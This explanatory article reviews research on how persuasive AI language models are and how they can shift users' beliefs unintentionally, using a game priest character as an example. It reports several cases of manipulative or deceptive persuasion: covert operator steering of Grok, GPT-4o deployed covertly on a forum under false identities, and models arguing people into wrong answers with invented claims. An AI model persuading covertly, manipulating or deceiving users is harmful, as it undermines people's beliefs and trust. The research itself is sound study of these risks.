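# Unintended persuasion by AI language models in games and other everyday products

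## What unintended persuasion is and how persuasion is measured

Unintended persuasion is a change in users' beliefs that neither the product's maker nor the user was aiming for. The risk has grown with language models, AI systems that write text by continuing the text they receive. Companies now put these models into games, study aids and companion apps. In text conversation, the best models change minds more effectively than expert human persuaders, and a product may include this ability even when the company has no use for it.

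In a fantasy game, a language model might write a priest's lines live, in reply to whatever the player types. The studio has instructed the model to persuade the player's character to join an order of monks who believe that fate has fixed everyone's place and that peace comes from accepting it. If the priest succeeds, the player's character takes the vows, which is what the studio wanted and what the player signed up for. The player may also grow fond of the creed as fiction, which doesn't commit them to anything outside the game. But the player may also finish the game slightly more willing to believe that people in the real world do better to accept their lot than to fight it, an effect that neither the studio nor the player asked for.

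Each of these outcomes can occur without the others. One player might join the order for its healing spell but reject its creed. Another might refuse the vows out of loyalty to a rival guild and still become somewhat more fatalistic in real life. So a count of in-game conversions gives the studio almost no information about real-world beliefs, and a survey question such as "Did you find the priest convincing?" mostly measures fondness for the priest. To measure the belief, the studio has to ask players what they think about the world outside the game.

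### Persuasion, manipulation and the trouble with intent

Persuasion means using communication to change what a person believes, values or does. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasive language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) classify it as a form of influence, a category that also includes coercion. Persuasion works through a person's own thinking, and the person can in principle resist it. Rational persuasion openly uses reasons and evidence, while manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Jones and Bergen treat deception as manipulation that works by planting false beliefs. They concede that there may be no sharp line between these categories, since a speaker who mentions only the true facts that support their case is hard to classify.

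The priest could persuade the player by giving reasons or by manipulation. If he argues that worrying about things beyond one's control wastes effort, the player can inspect that reason and reject it. But if the player has mentioned a recent death in the family and the priest picks that moment to press the creed, that is manipulation. Both can shift a real-world belief that the studio never meant to affect, so banning manipulative tricks is worthwhile but does not remove the risk.

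Persuasion by language models is hard to define because we normally say that someone persuades us when they intend to, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) drops the requirement of intent and defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. Jones and Bergen argue that such definitions blur the difference between a random falsehood and misleading output that responds to rewards or instructions. One solution they discuss is to look for causes instead of intentions, such as persuasive writing in the training data, a reward for persuading during training, or an instruction in the prompt.

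When judging a product, it is simpler to ask what its maker and user intended than what the model intended. If someone asks a chatbot for the best case against their own view and then changes their mind, the persuasion was intended, because the user asked for it. The answer is less clear when a studio's tests show that a priest character makes players more fatalistic and the studio releases the game anyway, because it does not intend the effect but knows about it.

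### Three ways it can happen

The clearest case of unintended persuasion is a side effect of ordinary helpful answers. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports on a study in *PNAS Nexus* in which AI-written history summaries subtly shifted readers' social and political opinions, even when the questions were neutral and the facts correct. The researchers attribute this to latent biases from training that affect how events are framed, according to AlphaGalileo's press release *AI's hidden bias*. A more unusual case is from 2022, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a conversational language model, was sentient. Google had asked him to check whether it used discriminatory language. Burtell and Woodside cite this as inadvertent persuasion because Google did not intend LaMDA to convince anyone that it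 was sentient. This single case shows that such persuasion can happen, but not how often it does.

The priest is a different case, in which persuasion meant for the fiction can also affect the player. Someone did plan this persuasion, but the plan was to win a made-up convert to a made-up faith. This should worry a studio more than a slanted history summary would, because the model is already arguing as well as it can, and only the player's sense that this is a story keeps those arguments from influencing the player's own views.

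Covert steering by an operator is deliberate persuasion. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) opens with that episode and then tests a subtler version. The study's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The operator intended this persuasion, but the study is still useful evidence because it measures what deliberate hidden persuasion achieves. The effect in ordinary use was far smaller than in conversations devoted to the issue.

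I think it is reasonable to treat that result as an upper limit on accidental persuasion by a general-purpose assistant, though the inference could be wrong.

It fails for the priest because the experiment's chatbot raised its topic at most once per relevant session, while the priest talks about the creed every time the player enters the temple.

### How a language model becomes a priest

Developers first train a model to predict how existing text continues, using hundreds of billions of words of novels, forum arguments, speeches and sermons. Predicting a character's next line requires some understanding of that character, so the model learns to simulate a great many characters. Later stages of training, called post-training, refine one of them, the helpful Assistant that people meet in a chatbot. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give this account in *The Persona Selection Model* but are unsure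 how complete it is. The maker of a product then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the conversation and that the user usually does not see. The priest's system prompt might be a page long, with a name, a manner of speaking, the history of the order and the line about winning the player over. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) notes that such a description can guide which persona the model expresses.

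In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity in each. They concluded that post-training only loosely tethers a model to the Assistant persona. In Google's Gemma 2 27B, "prophet" was among the five roles farthest from the Assistant. A game studio should therefore not assume that a model will remain as even-handed as the Assistant when it plays a character.

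### How an experiment measures persuasion

Someone who agrees more with fatalism after talking to the priest may have changed their answer for other reasons. People answer slightly differently when asked the same question twice, and some give the answer they think the researcher wants. A persuasion experiment has to separate these effects from the effect of the conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that is now fairly standard. Participants first rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each of them to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a control conversation in which an AI chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same stance again. Random assignment makes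 the groups alike on average before the conversation, and the control group accounts for the effects of chatting and of answering the question twice. The remaining difference between the groups is the persuasive effect, measured in percentage points (pp) on the 0 to 100 scale.

Suppose a studio recruits 400 players and asks how strongly they agree that "most people do better to accept their lot than to fight it". Half of them, chosen at random, then play an hour of the game with the priest as designed. The other half play the same hour with a priest who talks only about herbs and the road north.

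| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priest preaches the creed | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Priest talks about herbs | 40 | 42 | +2 |

The persuasive effect is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. Without the control group, the studio would have reported 6 points and wrongly attributed the extra 2 to the creed.

Many researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely opinions vary in a group, so they can compare studies that use different rating scales. If the players' ratings have an SD of 25 points, the 4 pp effect is 4 ÷ 25 = 0.16 SD, and an effect of 0.10 SD is 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 pp. The conversion depends on the group and the question. Among players who disagree more sharply, with an SD of 32, the same 4 pp effect is 0.125 SD.

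Chance can also produce a gap of this size. With 200 players in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two "after" averages is 25 × √(2/200) = 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 9 pp, so the studio could not rule out an effect of zero. Adjusting for the "before" ratings would narrow the interval. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8 across players, the adjustment multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, which reduces it to 1.5 points and gives an interval of roughly 1 to 7 pp.

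Even a precise average doesn't show how the shift was distributed among players. If the average is 4 points, every player might have shifted by 4, or one in ten by 40 and the rest not at all, and a studio would want to know which.

"Percentage points" can mean points on a 0 to 100 attitude scale or a change in the share of people who hold a view, and the two are easily confused. When Velez and colleagues gave people one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, attitudes moved by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 of a point on a five-point scale. That is about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale. They also report 21 percentage points for the same conversation, but this is the change in the share of people who would support a payment of $1,500 a month. It can be the larger figure because a modest shift in average agreement can move many people from neutral to in favour. The 21 is not comparable with figures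 from Hackenburg and colleagues, which measure a different quantity.

How to interpret a measured effect for a product also depends on whom the researchers count and when they survey them. Velez and colleagues average over everyone they assigned to the stealth chatbot, including people with whom the topic never came up, which is close to what the maker of a product needs to know. Hackenburg and colleagues measure people who had the conversation. Because an effect measured minutes later may fade, they surveyed participants in their attitude studies again five to ten months later. The delay also helps distinguish real changes in attitude from answers people gave only because they thought the researchers wanted to hear them, since people are unlikely to keep that up for so long.

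### Where the worry came from

Early warnings about AI persuasion were mostly about tools that people would deliberately use on others. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) described six kinds, from better-targeted propaganda to drugs that make people suggestible. One was a chatbot with millions of daily users that a company optimises for engagement and later retrains to push an ideology. Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation and expected progress to be gradual, with defences improving too.

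Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) argues that developers could build a persuasive system without setting out to, because training on naive customer feedback would tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already believe. Burtell and Woodside made the more general point in 2023 that even systems nobody explicitly designed to persuade may do so in practice.

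On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the subject to a much larger audience. He predicted in a post that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (reproduced in Tadepalli, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026). Two years later his concern had moved closer to unintended persuasion. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he described a world in which everyone talks to the same model and "it just subtly convinces you of something", with no intention behind it (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade.

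## How persuasive current models are when told to persuade

Three years after Altman's prediction, the best language models do out-persuade expert humans, at least in typed conversations about policy. They shift people's stated views by about 13 percentage points, compared with about 8 for elite debaters. Researchers got these figures by instructing a model to persuade, much as the studio instructs the priest. The figures don't measure how often users of a real product encounter this ability.

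### Models against debaters and canvassers

The main evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, a persuader argued for one of ten British policy proposals, and the targets did not know whether they were typing to a human or a machine. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and each had instructions to persuade by supplying information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found this approach most effective in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025).

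The researchers sought strong human opponents. They used 132 ordinary online workers as a baseline. They also put 1,154 online workers through a four-round knockout tournament over three weeks and invited roughly the top tenth to face the models. They recruited 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals by voting on which ones they could argue best. The researchers also recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and a typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

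| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Human effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners (87) | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 bonus per conversation, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30 an hour, same prizes, about £8.50 bonus per conversation, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
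| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 an hour, same prizes, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Because a group average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two studies. The best, a debater, reached 9.9 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for the models. The estimation method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, so it could understate an exceptional persuader's effect. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the models' effect, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if the humans were as persuasive as the models.

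Models were more persuasive than humans on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. The gap was larger when people knew little about the issue or initially opposed the proposal. Among those initial opponents, 48% ended up in favour after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the machine

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap from both ends. They invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, check which of their own past conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect reached 9.7 pp, the highest of any human group, but the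 improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Measured against the models in the same study, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table is smaller because it compares the debaters with the models' average over all three studies.)

Limiting the AI's length and speed worked much better. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while a model produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

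This test changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered. Even with shorter, slower replies, the model was as persuasive as champion debaters who had done about 16 hours of paid research. Its effect was nearly 10 points, twice that of a random layperson. A priest who speaks two or three sentences at a time is probably closer to this version than to the one that writes 300-word replies, so short lines would probably leave most of the effect in place.

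Hackenburg and colleagues think length and speed matter so much because they increase claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted models made about 37 and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasive effect between models and humans. Ratings from the people being persuaded also fit this explanation. The restriction lowered their scores for argument strength and for how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered enjoyment and the sense of being understood by only 6 or 7. Emphatic wording does not explain the models' lead over humans, since the models used fewer words like "completely".

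Nobody assigned the number of claims at random, however, and groups that made more claims also differed in other ways. The 89% describes averages for 13 groups and is weak evidence about any single conversation. The same pattern would appear if each claim added a little, if a longer list were more likely to contain the one argument that moves a particular person, or if people took the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

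The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well (75% of the variation) than the total number of claims did. People were also not good at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up.

It is therefore hard to apply the 13-point figure to a creed. An argument for accepting one's fate can draw on very few statistics, compared with dozens for a new tax. If persuasion comes mostly from factual claims, the priest should be less persuasive than a model arguing about policy. But a model can also invent facts about the real world to support a sermon, and players may not notice.

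### What remains after ten months

In September 2026, after a median of ten months, the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the attitude experiments, about two-thirds of the total. Among these participants, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

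About a seventh of the AI's effect remained. That is small, but it came from one short conversation, and people had most of a year to hear other views or forget it. A priest in a game can return to the same theme in every session. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it, and this is probably the most important gap in their results for a product that people use every week.

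### From opinions to actions

Moving a slider on a survey costs participants nothing, so the fourth experiment measured how much money they donated. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised giving by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

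Hackenburg and colleagues describe the model as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly lie between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations. The canvassers also had to type, so they couldn't use the voice and presence they rely on at work. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

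In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Anyone who agreed to sign had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

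The versions of the AI that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most people to sign a petition. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The most effective prompt for getting signatures let the model combine all the strategies and raised signing by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

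Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that effects on attitudes and on behaviour are uncorrelated. The evidence for a complete lack of correlation is weak, because they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other. With 8 data points, only a correlation above about 0.7 would have reached significance. The reversed ranking of the factual approach is harder to dismiss. A studio could therefore survey its players, find little change in opinion, and still miss a player who was already inclined to fatalism and now acts on it, for example by not applying for a better job.

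### Voters and campaign advertisements

Political views are thought to be especially hard to change. In a study published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had a model argue for a candidate before the 2024 election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Vargiu and Nai's commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to stay respectful and factual and to tailor its arguments to their stated preferences.

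Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Donald Trump. In Canada and Poland the shift was about ten points. In a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, it was roughly 10 to 14 points, and PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* links this larger shift to the fact that people were less divided by party on the topic. Few players will have views on fate and acceptance that follow party lines, so the shift in their views may be closer to that in the psychedelics experiment than to that in the presidential one.

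Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is uncertain how the results would transfer to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). They still changed their answers, which suggests that telling a game's players that a priest character wants to convert them may not be enough to protect their views.

Smithsonian magazine also gives the researchers' comparison with professional video advertisements, which typically shift views on policy by about 4.5 points, but that number comes from other studies with other participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared models and video directly as part of two experiments with 19,145 people. A chat with one of four models raised the share of people who supported cheaper in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of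 a human advocate raised it by 13.5. These figures are shares of people, not points on an attitude scale. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.6 for the models and 5.9 for the video, but the video had failed to load, so Chen and colleagues adjusted a figure from an earlier study to estimate its effect.

The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chats typically ran to seven turns, with about 600 words from the model. Some of the chats' advantage may therefore come from the extra time people spent with the argument. This hardly matters for judging a product, because people also spend that extra time with a talking character.

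### Differences between models

Chen and colleagues tested seven models. In both experiments, Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive on average and xAI's Grok the least. Claude Opus 4.6 was also consistently the most persuasive model in the expert study. But persuasiveness depended a lot on the instructions, which the averages don't show. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the instruction to supply information. The figures below, from the second experiment in November 2025, are changes in the share of people who took the model's side.

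| Model | Both instructions (pp) | Plain (pp) | Information (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 scores higher than Claude with the plain instruction but falls to last place with the other. The standard errors range from about 2 to 5 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The drop in GPT-5's score looks more reliable, because GPT-4.1 also dropped in the first experiment, from 17.1 with the plain instruction to 12.7 with the other.

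Rewriting the system prompt can affect persuasiveness as much as switching to another supplier's model, so a studio cannot look up a model's persuasiveness as a fixed property. The studio also cannot count on the model to refuse to persuade. Across both experiments, Chen and colleagues mention only one conversation in which a model refused to argue for its assigned side and discussed both sides instead.

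### Right answers and wrong ones

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on questions with correct answers. This makes it easier to tell than with policy questions whether people who changed their minds were better or worse off. In the study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the software secretly told the persuader whether to push the right answer or the wrong one.

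People working alone got 70% of the questions right. They got 82% right when Claude argued for the right answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders moved people less in both directions, to 78% and 62%. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, did about as well overall as the humans from the first experiment, though it was still better at misleading people.

Claude's advantage over human persuaders also shrank over the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly a point with each question, mostly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they took its advice less often afterwards (61% of the time, down from 73%). The same experience did not make quiz takers less likely to follow human persuaders.

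That is mildly reassuring about long contact with a persuasive AI, but only if people can notice when it misleads them. A quiz taker who knows a country's capital can notice a wrong answer, but a player who is told that worry is wasted effort has nothing to check the claim against, and may never have the experience that made quiz takers wary.

### Why older studies found a tie

Until about 2024, studies typically found that AI and humans persuade equally well. A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. According to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, AI matched humans at changing attitudes and behaviour but was worse at changing intentions. In *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues reported three experiments with 4,829 people, in which messages written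 by language models changed opinions even on an assault weapons ban. According to Linch, Anthropic tested Claude 3 in 2024 and found it roughly as persuasive as human writers.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found that models and humans differed in persuasiveness by 0.02 SD, which is half a point on a 0 to 100 scale with an SD of 25.

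This is compatible with the newer results. Of the twelve comparisons in the seven studies, five used models from the GPT-3 generation and seven used a single written message with no conversation. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues attribute most of that variation to the combination of model, format and topic, but twelve comparisons are too few to show how much each contributes.

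Newer experiments suggest that message length and model quality both matter. In the speed-and-length test, models lost their lead over the coached debaters when they had to write replies of about 55 words. Five of the twelve older comparisons used messages of under 200 words, which would have removed the same advantage. An earlier study by the team that ran the advertisement experiment used a similar set-up to compare an older Claude model with campaign advertisements, and found no significant difference. The advertisement experiment used models from August 2025 and found the AI clearly more persuasive.

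### Is "superhuman" the right word?

Hackenburg and colleagues came close to testing models against the best human persuaders under the same rules, but only in typed conversations of a few minutes about a policy, with a stranger who was paid to take part. No human in their study reliably beat the models. However, this format favors fast writers, and when the models were limited to human speed and length, the result was a draw. The researchers also acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than the people they recruited.

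It is still an open question whether the results hold for speech. Rapport and physical presence may help humans more than machines, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. The evidence is even less informative about long relationships, because the human persuaders were strangers to their audience, and many people listen more readily to a friend or their doctor. A companion app or a game character might gain some of the same trust over months, which an experiment built on short chats with a stranger cannot measure.

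Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, uses a much wider definition of persuasion. It takes in deception, relationship-building, mass persuasion and even the invention of new religions. Linch sorts ability into four levels:

- the median human
- the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales
- the best humans, with Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion as one example
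- genuinely superhuman persuasion, meaningfully better than all of these in several important ways

Linch's best guess, in October 2026, is that AI stands somewhere between the first two.

This placement is a judgement. No test exists for persuasion in this wide sense, and Linch calls the levels crude. Linch accepts that the experiments put models at or above the level of professionals, but gives more weight to a general impression that AI persuasion has had little effect on the world. That impression has some support. Tadepalli looked for signs of mass persuasion by AI and found none, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that turning the ability into real influence may be the harder part. But a lack of visible influence could also mean that few people have tried, or that audiences will not stay for the whole conversation. Neither would show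 that the models are poor at persuading someone who is already listening, as a player in the temple is.

Experiments may understate what models can do. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written in the style of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of human posts. Researchers in Zurich later ran GPT-4o covertly on the forum itself, and it reached the 98th percentile for changing minds. Linch reports both figures. The first measures the quality of arguments and the second their success, so the gap is only suggestive. The Zurich accounts also lied freely about who they were, with one claiming to be a rape victim and another a trauma counsellor. Most experiments forbid this kind of manipulation.

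The closest evidence on whether models can win people over to a creed comes from studies of conspiracy theories. Linch describes a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in such theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up in which models also talked people into conspiracy beliefs. These beliefs are deeper convictions than views on a policy proposal, but they are still mainly about what happened. A creed also involves a way of living, which the surveys in these experiments did not measure.

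## What makes a model's arguments persuasive

Models shift people's views on policy questions by about 13 points. Whether the priest could come close to that depends on what causes the shift. Researchers have varied the likely causes one at a time, including a model's size, its training, its instructions and what it knows about the listener. Training and instructions matter most, largely because they change how many facts, or apparent facts, the model presents. Only some of these causes are present to any great extent in a game.

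### Training and instructions matter more than size

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average, and the average condition had a persuasive effect of 9.4 percentage points. The table shows how much each change added.

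| Lever | Comparison | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | GPT-4.5 in a chat, against a 200-word message it wrote | 3.6 |
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025, against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Selecting replies for persuasion, open models | Most persuasive of at least 12 drafts, against no selection | 2.3 |
| Selecting replies for persuasion, commercial models | The same | 0.6 |
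| Instruction to supply information | Against "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Model size | Ten times the computation in training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | Personal information about the listener, against none | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative increases, so the 27% is a rise from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

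The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Selecting replies this way made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations had no detectable effect on their persuasiveness.

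The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o probably matters more to a studio. They were about the same size but differed in OpenAI's post-training, whose details are not public. If a supplier updates the model behind the priest, the priest could become a third more persuasive even though the studio hasn't changed its prompt.

The evidence on size is less clear. The gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase is for all the models together, and it was similar among open models given identical post-training. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the gain was 0.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. An earlier study in *PNAS*, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), compared single messages from 24 models. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size,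 and the advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent and on topic.

A studio therefore can't make the priest harmless by choosing a small model that runs on the player's computer. Based on the trend in the *Science* study, a model trained with a hundredth of the computation would score about 3 points below the 10.6 that a leading model achieved.

### Knowing the listener adds little

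Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to each person, which many people had worried models would do, added no more than 1 point to a model's persuasive effect in any version they tested. In the simplest version, the model received the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. Other versions used training data that also covered nine further details, such as age, gender and party.

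Other evidence suggests that personal information matters more. Reason magazine reports on a 2025 debate experiment in which researchers were concerned by how persuasive an AI became when it had basic personal information about its opponent. Human debaters did not improve when they had the same information.

Even without a profile, a model can read what a person types and answer their particular objection. The 0.4 points measure only what the model gains from knowing things about the person in advance. They are also weak evidence about companion apps, which can draw on months of personal conversations, far more than someone's age and political party.

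A model may not need to work out what its listener wants in order to persuade them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game about choosing between three policy proposals. For example, the persuader wanted the target to choose A, but the target initially preferred C and didn't know four facts about the proposals. The target would choose B if it learned all four, so to win, the persuader had to reveal only the two that made A look best to that target.

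The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in one condition, but had to find out by asking in the other. In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully and responded only to relevant facts, so charm and rhetoric had no effect. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when it could see what the target knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to ask. Humans did moderately well in both conditions.

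When the targets were humans instead of the program, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, although its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's state of mind. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade without planning around the listener's thoughts, for example by using rhetoric that works on most people. The result comes from one model released in 2025, and newer ones may plan better. The studio could search the priest's reasoning for schemes against the player and find nothing, even if the priest is changing players' minds.

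### Facts, and statements that look like facts

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight instructions for making a model persuasive, some based on well-known theories of persuasion. The instruction to supply information worked best. Two techniques that psychologists have studied closely did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, and the other was deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal experience.

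Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Like the result from the contest with expert humans, this is only a correlation between averages.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides better evidence about what causes persuasion. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, had a model argue against it, and removed one feature of the conversation at a time. With nothing removed, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Belief still fell by 9 to 12 points when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or told the model to inform people without trying to persuade them.

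The effect clearly weakened only when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. The model still told people that the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by just 3.8 points. In a second experiment, people who chatted about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, lowered their ratings by 1.4 points, so the true effect of this approach may be only 2 or 3 points.

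Asking the model to be brief halved the length of its replies but did not detectably reduce their persuasive effect. The model mostly cut friendly and rhetorical material and kept two-thirds of its claims. That may be why brevity mattered much less here than in the contest with expert debaters, where limits on speed and length removed about two-thirds of the claims. However, each comparison could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so brevity may still moderately reduce the effect.

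A single message tailored to the person's belief also kept about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue, so the back-and-forth mattered less than it seems. The uncertainty range, 58% to 101%, is wide enough to be compatible with the gain from conversation in the *Science* study, where the single message was general.

Practical information may help a model persuade people about decisions on how to live. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. Its success came partly from concrete help, such as naming vegan brands or particular universities. The human persuaders were better at asking questions.

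Detail and tone also matter in very short exchanges. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 people AI answers about facts and opinions and varied both features. Answers with more sources, facts and statistics moved beliefs about 4 points further. Hedged answers moved people by 10.6 points on average, plainly worded ones by 15.6, and ones with phrases like "undoubtedly" by 13.2. Compared with hedged answers, only the plainly worded ones made people significantly more likely to switch sides. The experiment had no group without an AI answer, so the differences between styles are more reliable than the total shifts.

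### Arguing people into false beliefs

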